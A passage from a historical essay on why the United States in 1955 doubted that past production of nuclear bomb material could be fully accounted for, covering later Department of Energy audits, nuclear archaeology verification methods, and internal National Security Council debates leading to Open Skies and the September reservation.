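Plutonium discarded as waste was even harder to account for. At Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that worked with plutonium for American weapons, operators recorded discarding 0.5 kilograms in fiscal year 1955, which ended seven weeks after the Soviet offer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) revises that to 8 kilograms, more than the 6.2 kilograms in a Nagasaki-type bomb. For 1954 to 1970 as a whole, the estimate rose from about 330 to 1,100 kilograms. The original figures were too low because the operators could not properly measure the plutonium in their waste containers, not because they were hiding any.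 But a government that had been hiding plutonium could have given the same explanation, and inspectors would have had to dig up the waste to check it.

Searching for the missing bombs could not have replaced the accounts, because inspectors could confirm a suspicion about a particular box but could not search a whole continent. The factories that make bomb material are large. By the mid-1950s the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had about 5,000 stages, and the Hanford reactors needed a river to cool them. But the plutonium in a Nagasaki-type bomb would make a ball only about nine centimetres across. It gives off mostly alpha particles, which a sheet of paper stops, and the few neutrons and gamma rays that escape are hard to pick out at a distance, especially through shielding.

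A hidden store would not spoil either. *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), by the staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called fissile materials the first weapon components that would never, for practical purposes, become obsolete. A government could put them in a new type of bomb decades later. Tritium is different, since half of it decays in about 12 years.

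### What a gap is worth in bombs

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a state has made 2,000 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors can establish the total to within 5 percent. They cannot rule out that 100 kilograms are missing. At 6 kilograms a bomb, that is enough for 16 bombs. If the state has made ten times as much and the inspectors are just as good, the possible shortfall is 1,000 kilograms, enough for 166 bombs. In general:

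bombs that could be hidden = stock × percentage error / material per bomb

The gap therefore grows with the stock even if the accounting gets no worse. To keep the gap the same size, inspectors would have to become ten times more accurate whenever the stock grew tenfold. Better bomb design also increases the number of bombs that the unaccounted-for material could make. Wellerstein cites an estimate that designs tested in 1948 used only 2 to 2.5 kilograms of plutonium, with a similar amount of enriched uranium. At 2.5 kilograms each, the same 100 kilograms would be enough for 40 bombs.

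The gap is the amount that a government could keep back without inspectors detecting it from the accounts. None of this is an estimate of how much anyone has hidden, which might be zero. Inspectors might even find more material than they expected.

How much that matters depends on what the parties have agreed:

| Agreement | 16 hidden bombs | 166 hidden bombs |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | The only nuclear arsenal, if the other side complies | The same, but ten times larger |
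| 200 bombs each | 8 percent more than the other side | 83 percent more |
| 1,000 bombs each | 1.6 percent more | 17 percent more |
| Production cut-off | No violation | No violation |

If both sides had promised to have no bombs, a government with 16 could threaten 16 cities, and its rival could not reply in kind. Each side would have a reason to keep some bombs, knowing that the other might be keeping 16. The same 16 would change very little if both sides openly held several hundred. With the larger gap, a treaty that allowed 200 bombs each would be a bad deal for a government whose rival might have 166 more. The larger the unaccounted stock, the more bombs a treaty would have to allow each side to be safe.

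A production cut-off would leave existing stocks in place, so nobody would need to know their size. Inspectors would have to monitor known plants and search for secret ones, which is a serious task, but missing plutonium records from 1949 would not make it harder. A cut-off would also stop the amount of unaccounted-for material from growing.

A hidden bomb is less useful without an aircraft or missile to carry it, so governments could offset some of the uncertainty about material by limiting those too. Fetter (1997), in a later study of how to verify complete nuclear disarmament, suggested expanding existing arrangements to monitor limits on all delivery vehicles. He also treated what counts as "adequate" verification as partly political. Governments on reasonably good terms might accept a risk of 16 hidden bombs that enemies would not.

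### How the gap grew between 1946 and 1955

When the United States first proposed international control in 1946, it had little enough bomb material for accounting errors to be manageable. By Wellerstein's figures, it had made about 269 kilograms of plutonium by the end of that year and shipped about 1,100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. A 5 percent error would have covered enough plutonium for two Nagasaki-type bombs, but less than the 64 kilograms of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb.

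Technical papers that the United States gave the United Nations in 1946 set a rough standard for how much cheating would matter. As the Joint Committee's staff later quoted it, the smallest violation worth counting was one secret bomb a year or five over any period. The papers called this choice arbitrary, and it referred to new production, but it can also be used to judge gaps in the accounting for old stocks. If the accounting had a 5 percent error, material for five Nagasaki-type bombs could be missing once a state had made about 620 kilograms of plutonium. At Hanford's rate of early 1947, the United States would have reached that total in about 1950. For Hiroshima-type bombs the threshold is 6.4 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, which American production passed in fiscal year 1950, according to annual figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*.

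So the problem became serious, by the standard of 1946, about five years before the Soviet offer. People who followed the subject knew this. In a 1950 study whose every statement they had cleared for publication, the Joint Committee's staff wrote that a state might declare most of its fissile material and conceal the rest, and that the problem "intensifies as time passes". Krishna Menon was therefore right in December 1955 that the difficulty was not news. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) records American officials discussing it among themselves that January.

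But the size of the problem was new. By the middle of 1955, American plants had made about 51 tonnes of uranium enriched to 90 percent or more, nearly fifty times what had reached Los Alamos by the end of 1946. They had made more than three-fifths of it in the previous two fiscal years. A 5 percent error on that amount is about 2.6 tonnes, enough for 40 Hiroshima-type bombs, and more efficient designs would have needed less uranium per bomb.

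Plutonium capacity was growing too. In 1946 Hanford's three reactors had a combined design output of 750 megawatts. By April 1955 Hanford had eight reactors with a design output of 5,650 megawatts, and five more were running at Savannah River in South Carolina. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, the Hanford reactors alone could make nearly enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb each day they all ran at full power. The two largest, which had almost two-thirds of Hanford's capacity, started up in January and April 1955.

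These figures are American, but Washington was worried about the Soviet stock. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in 1949 and had fewer bombs than the United States, so the same percentage error would have hidden less material there. On the arithmetic alone, Moscow had more to fear from hidden material than Washington did. However, American inspectors would have had to start with Soviet records that no foreigner had ever seen, and they had no reason to assume an error as small as 5 percent.

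The United States was also making the problem worse by choosing to keep producing bomb material. Its total output of highly enriched uranium of all grades was about 75 tonnes by mid-1955 and 1,045 tonnes by 1996, so 93 percent of the material that auditors later had to trace did not yet exist when Stassen announced the reservation. A government worried mainly about accounting for this material therefore had a strong reason to want production to stop, though this does not make the doubt false.

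### What American auditors found later

After the Cold War, the U.S. government tried to account for all the fissile material it had ever made. Its auditors could visit every plant and ask for every file, and nobody was trying to deceive them. These conditions were about as good as international inspectors could have hoped for in 1955.

The results for plutonium came out in 1996. The United States had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes and had 99.5 tonnes left, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Facilities*. Most of the rest had gone into weapons tests, reactors and waste. But 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of everything acquired, was what the department's *Plutonium Removals* calls an "inventory difference," meaning plutonium that was listed in the records but not found by measurement. That is enough for 466 bombs at 6 kilograms each.

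The Department did not believe that anyone had stolen the missing plutonium. It blamed poor measurements, plutonium stuck in equipment, spills and clerical errors, and noted that the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences. About 68 percent of the total difference dated from before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate. Later work supports this explanation. By 2009 workers cleaning out old plants had recovered 0.4 tonnes, which reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes. The Department expected the underestimated waste from Rocky Flats to account for much of the remainder.

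Westinghouse Hanford's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* compared the official production figures for Hanford with independent calculations and operating data, and found that they consistently agreed. This suggests that the formula for plutonium production works well when the operating data are genuine, and that much of the difficulty in accounting for plutonium arises after it leaves the reactor.

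The U.S. Department of Energy finished its uranium history, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, in 2001 but released it only in 2006, after five years of requests and appeals under the Freedom of Information Act. It reports an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, enough for about 60 Hiroshima-type bombs. That was less than 0.4 percent of the 864 tonnes acquired, a much smaller share than for plutonium.

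That figure makes the accounts look somewhat better than they were. It leaves out differences inside the gaseous diffusion plants, where the auditors could not separate highly enriched uranium from the rest. It is also a net figure, so surpluses at some sites cancel part of the shortages at others. One weapons plant at Oak Ridge was short by 1,017 kilograms, while Savannah River had 422 kilograms more than its books showed. When the auditors tried to balance total uranium instead of uranium-235, the calculated and actual stocks differed by 9.6 tonnes, which the U.S. Department of Energy attributed mainly to missing records of blending before 1976.

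The auditors' first attempt contained more basic errors. In 1994 the Department, reporting in good faith on its own material, announced that the United States had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. It later raised this by 51 tonnes, or about 5 percent, because the first figure came from incomplete reports and left out some of the output of all three enrichment sites. *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001) acknowledges that for one of those sites, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, officials had also published the inventory difference for 1987 alone as if it were the total since 1945.

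With the 0.4 percent error of the later uranium audit, enough American weapon-grade uranium could have been unaccounted for in 1955 to make about three Hiroshima-type bombs, which is within the 1946 tolerance. With the 2.5 percent error of the plutonium audit, there could have been enough for 20. Foreign inspectors using 1955 instruments, and dealing with a government that might be lying, would probably have made larger errors than either audit. The claim that nobody could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons was therefore true. It would have been an exaggeration to call past production unknowable, since inspectors with good access could have accounted for most of it.

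### South Africa and nuclear archaeology

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear bombs and then given them all up. It dismantled six, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of enriched uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Fetter mentions that people had raised concerns about the declaration. The Agency's inspectors checked the enrichment plant's operating records and at first found that the uranium-235 did not balance. After more analysis, they concluded in 1993 that the amount the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared.

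This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. South Africa had made its bomb material at a single small plant, its staff helped the inspectors, and the government wanted the world to believe it. Even then, the inspectors found only that the figures were consistent, which is weaker than proof that nothing was missing. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had far more material to account for and were far less willing to open their files.

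If a government's records are suspect, inspectors need evidence that it cannot easily rewrite. Fetter's 1993 paper proposed finding it in the old plants themselves, an approach he called nuclear archaeology. While a reactor runs, some neutrons hit the graphite and steel that hold it together, and turn traces of calcium and nickel there into radioactive forms that last for a century or much longer. For modest exposures the relation is simple:

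radioactive atoms formed ≈ original atoms × chance of absorbing a neutron × total neutron exposure

An inspector can drill samples from several dozen points in the core, measure the radioactive atoms in them, work out how many neutrons passed through the core in its lifetime, and from that estimate how much plutonium was made. Carbon-14 is a poor choice for this measurement in graphite because nitrogen also produces it, and 8 parts per million of nitrogen produce as much as the graphite itself.

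Fetter estimated the overall error at about 10 percent. The laboratory measurements are accurate to within a few percent, and most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the reactor's design and history. He conceded that even 10 percent might seem optimistic, but argued that the inspected government would supply those details. The method therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the inspectors' dependence on the government's records. It also cannot distinguish plutonium production from tritium production.

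For uranium, Fetter proposed testing the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-234, and enrichment to bomb grade removes slightly more of it from the tails than enrichment for reactor fuel does. As a result, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails differs by 10 to 12 percent between the two processes. Inspectors could use this difference to detect whether a government had declared one product as the other, but they would need a sample of the original ore, because the uranium-234 content of ore can itself vary by more than 10 percent. They could also date the tails from their decay products.

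A government could also hide the tails, but they are bulky. Fetter estimated that concealing a tenth of American production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium. The mass balance given earlier suggests closer to 20,000 tons, which is still a lot to hide, and he thought aerial radiation surveys might find a large store. Small amounts would be easier to hide. The tails from making the uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb weigh about 10 tonnes, less than the contents of one of the large tanks in which American plants kept them.

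Researchers have since extended these methods. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, from an American national laboratory, argues that inspectors could use them to estimate a state's production even without a declaration to check. Others have proposed measuring the radioactive waste left over from plutonium separation and comparing it with simulations of the whole production history. They have tested this on an imaginary country. Such methods are best at detecting large deceptions. In the example above, a 10 percent error on 2,000 kilograms of plutonium is enough for 33 bombs. Even if the technique had been available during the Sub-Committee's talks, nearly forty years before it was developed, it would not by itself have let anyone certify that a country had no bombs.

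## What American officials said in private before the Soviet offer

American officials had been discussing the accounting problem in their secret papers since at least the middle of 1954, so they did not invent it to escape from the 10 May proposal. But they also had reasons for avoiding disarmament that had nothing to do with old plutonium, and they discussed those openly with each other.

### The papers of 1954

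In 1952 the State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Its members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, according to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). In the official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954*, Watson (1998) writes that the panel's advice included sharing more atomic information with American allies and saying as little as possible about disarmament at the United Nations. This advice concerned diplomacy and does not help show when the accounting doubt began.

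In September 1953 the National Security Council ordered an urgent review of American disarmament policy, which dated from 1951. It assigned the review to the Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's bomb material. They took more than a year and did not agree. By the time of the Soviet offer, the government had been reconsidering its position for 20 months.

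On 30 April 1954, two weeks before the Sub-Committee first met, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, commented on two draft American papers for the talks. They found both acceptable but opposed any disarmament negotiations at all, on the grounds that the Soviet Union broke its agreements and would use a new one to gain power. On 23 June they advised against seeking agreements with Moscow on disarmament or anything else until it had shown a change of attitude, for instance by concluding peace treaties with Germany and Austria. (It signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May 1955, five days after its disarmament offer.) Britain and France had put forward their plan, with the American delegation's support, twelve days before the Joint Chiefs gave this advice. Better accounting would not have met the Joint Chiefs' objection, because they objected to dealing with the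 Soviet government.

The accounting doubt appears in a draft general security policy that the Council debated that summer. Its drafters disagreed about disarmament and wrote two alternative passages. One, which Watson thinks came from the State Department, suggested considering a ban on nuclear weapons alone as a first step. In the other, the drafters argued that Soviet production of fissile material had already gone very far, and doubted that any safe and enforceable agreement was possible "so long as the Soviet regime and objectives remain substantially as they are today".

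This mixes a technical point with a political one. A new regime in Moscow would not have made old production records more accurate, but it might have been more willing to open its files, and other governments might have been more willing to accept the remaining error.

On 7 August the Council overruled the Joint Chiefs and decided to keep exploring an agreement, despite "serious question" whether any safe system was achievable in the foreseeable future. It also wanted to know whether some system of safeguards would be less risky for the United States than having no limits on armaments. That test is easier to pass than perfect accounting, because an agreement could leave some bombs unaccounted for and still be safer than an unlimited arms race. In the meetings that followed, officials sometimes argued from this test and sometimes from the stricter one.

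By the end of 1954 the State and Defense Departments had worked out opposing positions. State Department officials expected the Soviet Union to reach effective nuclear parity between about 1957 and 1959, so they thought an agreement to stop the arms race would help the United States. They were willing to proceed in stages, starting with the easiest subjects. The Defense Department was certain that the existing Soviet regime would never accept a plan that suited the United States. It opposed even testing Soviet intentions through negotiation, because this would put Washington under pressure to accept something dangerous. This reasoning directly answers Noel-Baker's later argument that the West could have tested the Soviet offer at little risk, though he would probably have taken it as an admission that the department did not want to negotiate.

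The two departments did agree that no disarmament plan should rely on Soviet good faith alone. They also agreed that merely standing by the UN plan for atomic control, which the General Assembly had endorsed in 1948, would be an unacceptable risk and would seem hypocritical to America's allies.

### The meeting of 4 January 1955

On 4 January 1955 John Foster Dulles called the responsible officials together to discuss the two departments' reports. The minutes, which the State Department later published, are a summary by Howard Meyers, a department official, so the wording is mostly his.

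Robert Bowie, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, opened by bluntly summarizing the Defense report of 11 December. He said its basic proposition was that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. Robert Anderson, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a milder version. He said the United States would probably keep a disarmament agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union, so it should accept only a system that could not be evaded. He also worried that American industry, which could then switch quickly to making weapons, would lose that ability under an agreement, while a dictatorship could switch back more easily.

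Major General Herbert Loper, also of the Defense Department, then asked for at least two changes in American policy, one of them on nuclear weapons. He said that no plan could guarantee their elimination because of "the impossibility of accounting fully for past production of fissionable materials", and that it was dangerous for the United States to keep saying it wanted to eliminate them. He mentioned a suggestion that the United States might support reducing their number instead, and thought a strengthened version of the UN plan would probably be suitable for this.

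Loper's conclusion follows from the accounting gap, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when both sides openly keep hundreds. If he had only been looking for an excuse, he would have had no need to add that a more modest agreement might be workable.

With his other change, Loper wanted the government to recognise that numerical limits on armed forces could not create a lasting military balance, because totalitarian states could easily upset it. The United States had proposed such limits in 1952, and the Western delegations were still demanding them in the Sub-Committee. The Pentagon's representative was therefore arguing against the principle behind the Western figures four months before Moscow accepted them. Loper also thought that Moscow would have to change its whole attitude to the world before it accepted proper inspection, and that it could show such a change more easily elsewhere,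 for example over Austria or Germany.

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that his agency had studied the technical side of the problem. He believed complete disarmament was technically impossible because nobody could ever be sure that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. He nevertheless read out a plan of the Commission's own. The parties would disclose extensive information about their nuclear and conventional arms, and inspectors would verify that it was accurate and complete. The United States would begin to cut its nuclear forces only after this verification. Strauss pointed out that if the Soviet Union refused, it would take the blame for the lack of progress.

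If the disclosures under this plan had to include old stocks of fissile material, then by Strauss's own reasoning inspectors could never have certified them as complete, and the United States would never have had to make its cuts. Strauss may not have noticed this, or he may have had a looser standard of completeness in mind. But a plan that never requires its proposer to make cuts, even if the other side accepts it, and embarrasses the other side if it refuses, is close to what Myrdal later accused both superpowers of producing.

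Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that any disarmament agreement would last unless governments first removed the causes of war. He expected cheating, and cited the German pocket battleships that had supposedly evaded the Washington Naval Treaty, though Germany was not a party to it. Dulles also doubted that the United States could work out a plan with a powerful country it did not trust. But he thought it had to keep trying, partly to keep its allies and partly because a refusal would look like a wish to preserve its nuclear superiority.

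Late in the meeting Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, said that the staff who would have to write a detailed plan needed to know whether the committee supported what he described as the concept in Loper's paper, that the plan should be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson said that he "would not buy such an approach" and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Dulles assumed that everyone wanted to look sincerely for an effective plan, and said that if he was wrong the question would have to go to the President. Strauss, Wilson and Loper agreed with him.

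Smith's question is some of the best evidence for the charge of pretext, though Loper's answer is also strong evidence against it. According to the minutes, Loper said his paper reflected the armed services' belief that no disarmament plan would be in America's interest without a basic change in Soviet intentions, but that this did not justify an unfair or insincere plan. He did not say that Smith had misread the paper. The idea of a deliberately unacceptable plan was familiar enough for an official to ask about it in front of two Cabinet members. But those present rejected it in a secret meeting, where they had no foreign audience to impress. This rejection is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they still had colleagues to impress and few people would endorse insincerity in front of a note-taker.

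### The argument over stopping production

During the January meeting Bowie had suggested a way round the accounting problem. He agreed that inspection was becoming harder as stocks of nuclear material grew, but wondered whether the two sides could start with something smaller than general disarmament and test inspection by monitoring a production cut-off. This would have avoided reconstructing past output.

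Bowie accepted that the difficulty was real, even though he wanted to go further towards an agreement than the Pentagon did and so had no reason to exaggerate it. His view matters because secret papers are not necessarily candid. The Defense Department was trying to win a dispute with the State Department, which gave it a strong reason to make disarmament sound technically hopeless.

The officials returned to his idea on 9 February, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, February 9, 1955* (1955). Anderson feared that if the two sides dealt with nuclear weapons separately from armies, the Soviet Union might hide some of its bombs and so overcome America's nuclear lead. This was a serious objection to abolishing nuclear weapons or cutting them deeply, but a much weaker one to a cut-off, which would have let both sides openly keep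 their existing bombs.

Strauss objected to the cut-off itself on industrial and military grounds. He said the United States had gone to great trouble and expense to develop uranium mining and milling, which were now paying off. If it stopped production, it would probably never be able to restart the industry and might never recover the momentum of its weapons programme. Bowie replied that the same was true of any disarmament programme, including existing American policy. Strauss conceded this, but said Bowie's scheme would let the Soviet Union hamper American nuclear production without accepting any other limit on its own strength.

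Strauss had told the same group five weeks earlier that nobody could ever confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons. He was probably right, and there is no reason to think he did not believe it. But when Bowie proposed a measure that did not depend on old production records, Strauss still opposed it, so his doubt about those records was plainly not what decided his position on it.

The Defense Department wanted agreements to move from less sensitive subjects to more sensitive ones, so it put the inspection of nuclear production plants in a later stage. Loper thought that reversing this order would endanger American security. But the delay would have worsened the problem he had described in January, because the plants would have made more material before anyone outside could measure it.

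Dulles was more open to a limited step than he had been in January, when he had leaned toward Loper's view. He pointed out that Eisenhower had already proposed one in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, when he suggested that the nuclear powers contribute some material to an international agency. Dulles wanted to see a specific proposal before judging the idea. Bowie added that the government had to weigh the risks of an agreement against the risks of carrying on without one while Soviet nuclear power grew. Dulles also said that he did not believe the government could risk appearing opposed to disarmament.

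### Eisenhower and the foolproof system

The National Security Council discussed the question the next day. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told the members that he would willingly abolish nuclear weapons, even without any reduction in conventional forces, if someone could show him a "really foolproof system" for doing it. He said he would "buy such a solution right this minute", but he had become convinced that no such system was possible. He had therefore gone back to supporting the American position at the United Nations, which tied nuclear and conventional disarmament together.

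The offer fitted American interests as Eisenhower understood them. Before nuclear weapons, he said, the industrial strength of the United States had made it reasonably sure that no enemy could destroy it in a war. Abolition would have restored that advantage. He had favored abolition until he decided that it could not be verified, and he gave this as his reason for changing his position. Of all the officials in these meetings, he was the one whose position was most clearly affected by doubts about verification, and his view counted most.

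Still, it was easy to promise to accept a system that he thought could not exist. "Foolproof" was a very demanding standard. The American technical papers of 1946 had treated a few secret bombs as tolerable, and only six months earlier the Council had asked whether safeguards could be less risky than an unlimited arms race. Dulles said it might be valid to wait for an absolutely foolproof system before taking any serious step, but doing nothing was also very risky. Eisenhower answered with the story of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms in return for Roman promises and then had to face the Roman army. That is an argument against trusting an enemy, and it would apply well beyond the control of plutonium.

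His commitment also covered only nuclear weapons. A doubt about bomb material could explain a refusal to cut armies only if the government insisted on dealing with nuclear weapons and armies together, and the President had just returned to that position in the Council.

Council members expected little from the next round of talks in London. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the United Nations, predicted that the talks would produce little but propaganda and would be largely "a cold war exercise". He said the delegation would not have to reveal its intentions. George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, replied that all the United States could do for now was avoid freezing its position.

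The Council then recommended that the President appoint a full-time official to review disarmament policy, the job that later went to Stassen. During the review, the United States would continue to support its current positions in public, including the UN plan, but would shift its emphasis to take account of "presently-accumulated stockpiles". It would also avoid any position that might seriously prejudice later proposals. Eisenhower approved these decisions the same day.

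The American delegation's instructions thus included both the accounting problem and the intention to keep other options open three months before the Soviet offer. The Council had also decided to keep backing the UN plan in public, although both departments had concluded by the end of 1954 that merely standing by it would look hypocritical to America's allies. The change of emphasis may have been meant to avoid that impression, but it was small, given that Loper and Strauss did not believe any plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons.

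### The warning in March

The delegation carried out the instruction in March 1955, when it told the Sub-Committee about the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials". The phrase is almost the same as the one in the minutes of Loper's January remarks. But Loper had called full accounting impossible, while the delegation spoke only of difficulties that raised doubt about a complete guarantee. The Americans thus expressed the doubt more strongly to each other than to the Soviet delegate, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been mainly a negotiating device.

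Washington knew of the accounting problem before the 10 May proposal, and the Soviet delegate had heard the warning about it before Moscow drew up its offer. The simplest version of the charge, that Washington invented the problem in response to the proposal or hid it until Moscow had made its concessions, is therefore wrong.

American officials already held this doubt in March, yet that spring their delegation joined Britain, France and Canada in sponsoring papers on the stages of disarmament and the principles of control. Washington entered its reservation only in September, after Moscow had accepted much of the Western plan. The doubt may have been sincere, but it cannot by itself explain why Washington changed its position when it did.

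The February decisions suggest an explanation more favorable to Washington than Noel-Baker's. The government regarded its existing positions as temporary and was still reviewing them when the Soviet offer arrived. But in London it had kept supporting a plan whose final goal its own experts thought was impossible to verify. That support carried little risk as long as the Soviet Union kept refusing, and Lodge, at least, had not expected the talks to test it.

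## How Washington withdrew its earlier positions, and the reasons it gave itself

Stassen had been reviewing American disarmament policy for seven weeks when the Soviet offer arrived. Sixteen days later, on 26 May, he reported to the National Security Council and advised the government to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. The Council then argued about what to propose instead and had still not decided in January 1956. The reservation came during this argument, when the government no longer believed in its old position but had not agreed on a new one.

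### Stassen's report of 26 May 1955

According to Condit's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (1998), Stassen assumed that inspectors could never find every existing nuclear weapon, so nobody could verify that a country had none. He also assumed that if the arms race continued, the Soviet Union would become able to destroy the United States. On these assumptions, both abolition and an unlimited arms race were too dangerous, so he proposed freezing armaments at their existing levels. The parties would disclose all their arms, keep the bombs they already had, and stop making and testing nuclear weapons, under an international commission with unrestricted rights of inspection.

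A freeze would stop the Soviet stockpile from growing while the American one was still larger. Stassen thought Moscow might accept it anyway, because it would keep nuclear weapons out of German, Japanese and Chinese hands, reduce the cost of the Soviet armed forces, stop the United States from adding bases around the Soviet Union, and make a nuclear war less likely.

At the Council meeting, Vice President Richard Nixon pointed out that an agreement between the two powers would eventually have to include Communist China, which the United States did not recognise. Stassen answered that this could wait five or possibly ten years. He said the United States would keep its "great nuclear capability" during that time, so it need not worry much if the Soviets smuggled "a few bombs" to the Chinese (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council*,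 1955, minutes later published by the State Department).

Stassen was talking about bombs passed to an ally, but his reasoning also applies to bombs hidden from inspectors. He saw the accounting gap as a reason to seek a different treaty.

Eisenhower largely agreed that trying to ban or eliminate nuclear weapons was unlikely to remove the danger. He wanted more attention to the aircraft, submarines and missiles that would carry them, and thought the control commission should be able to put radar stations in any country. He also warned that if Washington's thinking leaked to the Russians, they would treat it as their minimum and press for concessions he could not envisage.

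The two assumptions do not explain why Stassen's first phase included no troop cuts. It would have left the Soviet army at its existing size, even though Moscow had just accepted a ceiling of 1.5 million men. He considered the Soviet offer unacceptable because its control procedures were grossly inadequate. The criticism was reasonable, since Moscow had refused several Western demands on control. But the United States could have kept the ceiling and continued to demand better inspection.

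### The dispute in June

Stassen hoped that the government's "top two hundred policy-makers" could agree on a policy within about four weeks, in time for a summit. On 16 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the Secretary of Defense that Stassen's plan contained only a first step. In principle they preferred a comprehensive programme, to be carried out after or alongside a settlement of the other main international disputes. The Western governments had disliked a similar condition in the 10 May proposal.

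The Joint Chiefs also thought that Stassen had overestimated how well his plan would protect against surprise attack and had neglected the danger of smaller wars. They doubted that Moscow would accept permanent military inferiority, and they pointed out that Germany and Japan would not have finished rearming by 1957. They feared that world opinion would make it hard for the United States to leave an agreement even after serious Soviet violations.

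Stassen revised the plan on 23 June to meet some of these points. He added a freeze on foreign bases, troops stationed abroad and military budgets, let Germany and Japan build up to set levels, and allowed each party to take countermeasures if another seriously violated the agreement. The main disagreements remained. The Defense Department still preferred the existing arms race to any agreement it thought Washington was likely to get. The State Department wanted some reductions in the first phase and some hope of eventually eliminating nuclear weapons. Both departments wanted to make the plan more attractive to Moscow.

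In a second memorandum, on 27 June, the Joint Chiefs said that an arrangement negotiated "under the given condition of Soviet bad faith", with other major issues left for later, would endanger American security. Wilson endorsed their view the next day. In Condit's summary of the two memoranda, the Joint Chiefs did not mention the difficulty of accounting for old bomb material. They objected mainly to dealing with the Soviet government before it had changed its behaviour, and better measurements of plutonium would not have resolved that objection.

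Dulles was preparing his own position at the same time. On 29 June he sent five officials the second draft of a private memorandum for comment, according to the State Department. In the Council the next day, he and Eisenhower disagreed with the Joint Chiefs. Dulles said that the United States could not wait for political settlements and had to make some progress or risk losing its allies and overseas bases. He thought that Soviet leaders wanted some arms reduction because they had serious problems at home. By Condit's account, the freeze also appealed to its supporters because it would preserve American nuclear superiority.

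Eisenhower thought a freeze could be a basis for negotiation and would show whether Moscow had changed its mind about inspection. Noel-Baker later argued similarly for testing the Soviet offer, but Eisenhower wanted to test Moscow with an American proposal. Wilson said the United Nations' inspections in Korea had not impressed him. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added that effective inspection would require vast policing and spying systems on both sides.

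The President did not approve the plan. He told Stassen to first work out an acceptable inspection system in consultation with the departments. The United States therefore had no agreed disarmament policy three weeks before the Geneva summit. This may be why its leaders said nothing at the summit about the positions their delegates had taken that spring.

### How Open Skies filled the gap

The new idea came from separate work by Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, on the danger of surprise attack. On 18 and 19 July he discussed aerial photography in Paris with Stassen, Radford and two other defence officials. He and Stassen then went to Geneva to finish the proposal, which Eisenhower made on 21 July. Although Radford had taken part in Paris, nobody formally consulted the Joint Chiefs as a body until 29 July, when Wilson asked them to plan how to carry out the proposal.

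In the same speech, Eisenhower told the other leaders that the United States had not yet found a practical way to verify that all nuclear weapons had been destroyed. Open Skies avoided this problem because aircraft only had to photograph preparations for an attack, such as bombers on a runway, and not a few kilograms of plutonium hidden in a vault. Eisenhower thought that neither side would start an attack if each could see the other preparing one, and that governments might then trust each other enough to disarm.

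On 28 July, Eisenhower told the National Security Council about his exchanges with Khrushchev over Open Skies, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and mainly propaganda, and had asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower said he would if the Soviets accepted his. The next day Khrushchev remarked that people at conferences always made proposals they knew the other side would reject, and Eisenhower replied, "Take me up on my proposal." CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organisation, also treats Open Skies as a failed attempt at cooperation.

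Dulles told the same Council meeting that the proposal was dramatic but also a serious way to begin disarmament, and that the government should not follow it up like a propaganda stunt. He suggested sending Moscow a detailed note and, if the Soviets failed to accept the proposal, not criticising them for at least a month. He probably would not have urged this if he had thought the proposal was only for show.

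Dulles was less open about the bomb itself. The British and French did not feel able to oppose a reference to the Soviet proposal for a ban in the leaders' joint instructions to their foreign ministers, but the American delegation kept it out without the public noticing. Dulles said this gave them time to prepare public opinion, so that critics could not use American opposition to a ban on using nuclear weapons as proof that the United States opposed disarmament.

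In January 1956 Dulles explained that he opposed a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, which is separate from a ban on possession, because the United States had to remain free to use them if the Soviets started a war without them. He gave the Council no verification reason for opposing a ban on use. The reason he did give concerned how the United States planned to defend its allies, and it would have applied even if inspectors could have counted every Soviet bomb.

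### The reservation

On 5 August, two weeks after Eisenhower's speech, Stassen sent Dulles and Lodge the same letter about the coming Sub-Committee session. One paragraph would give earlier American positions "inactive status". Lodge accepted it, though he admitted that he was not sure he knew all of those positions. He asked how this would affect the British, French and Canadian positions, and warned that trying to get those governments' agreement before the session opened on 29 August could cause serious delay.

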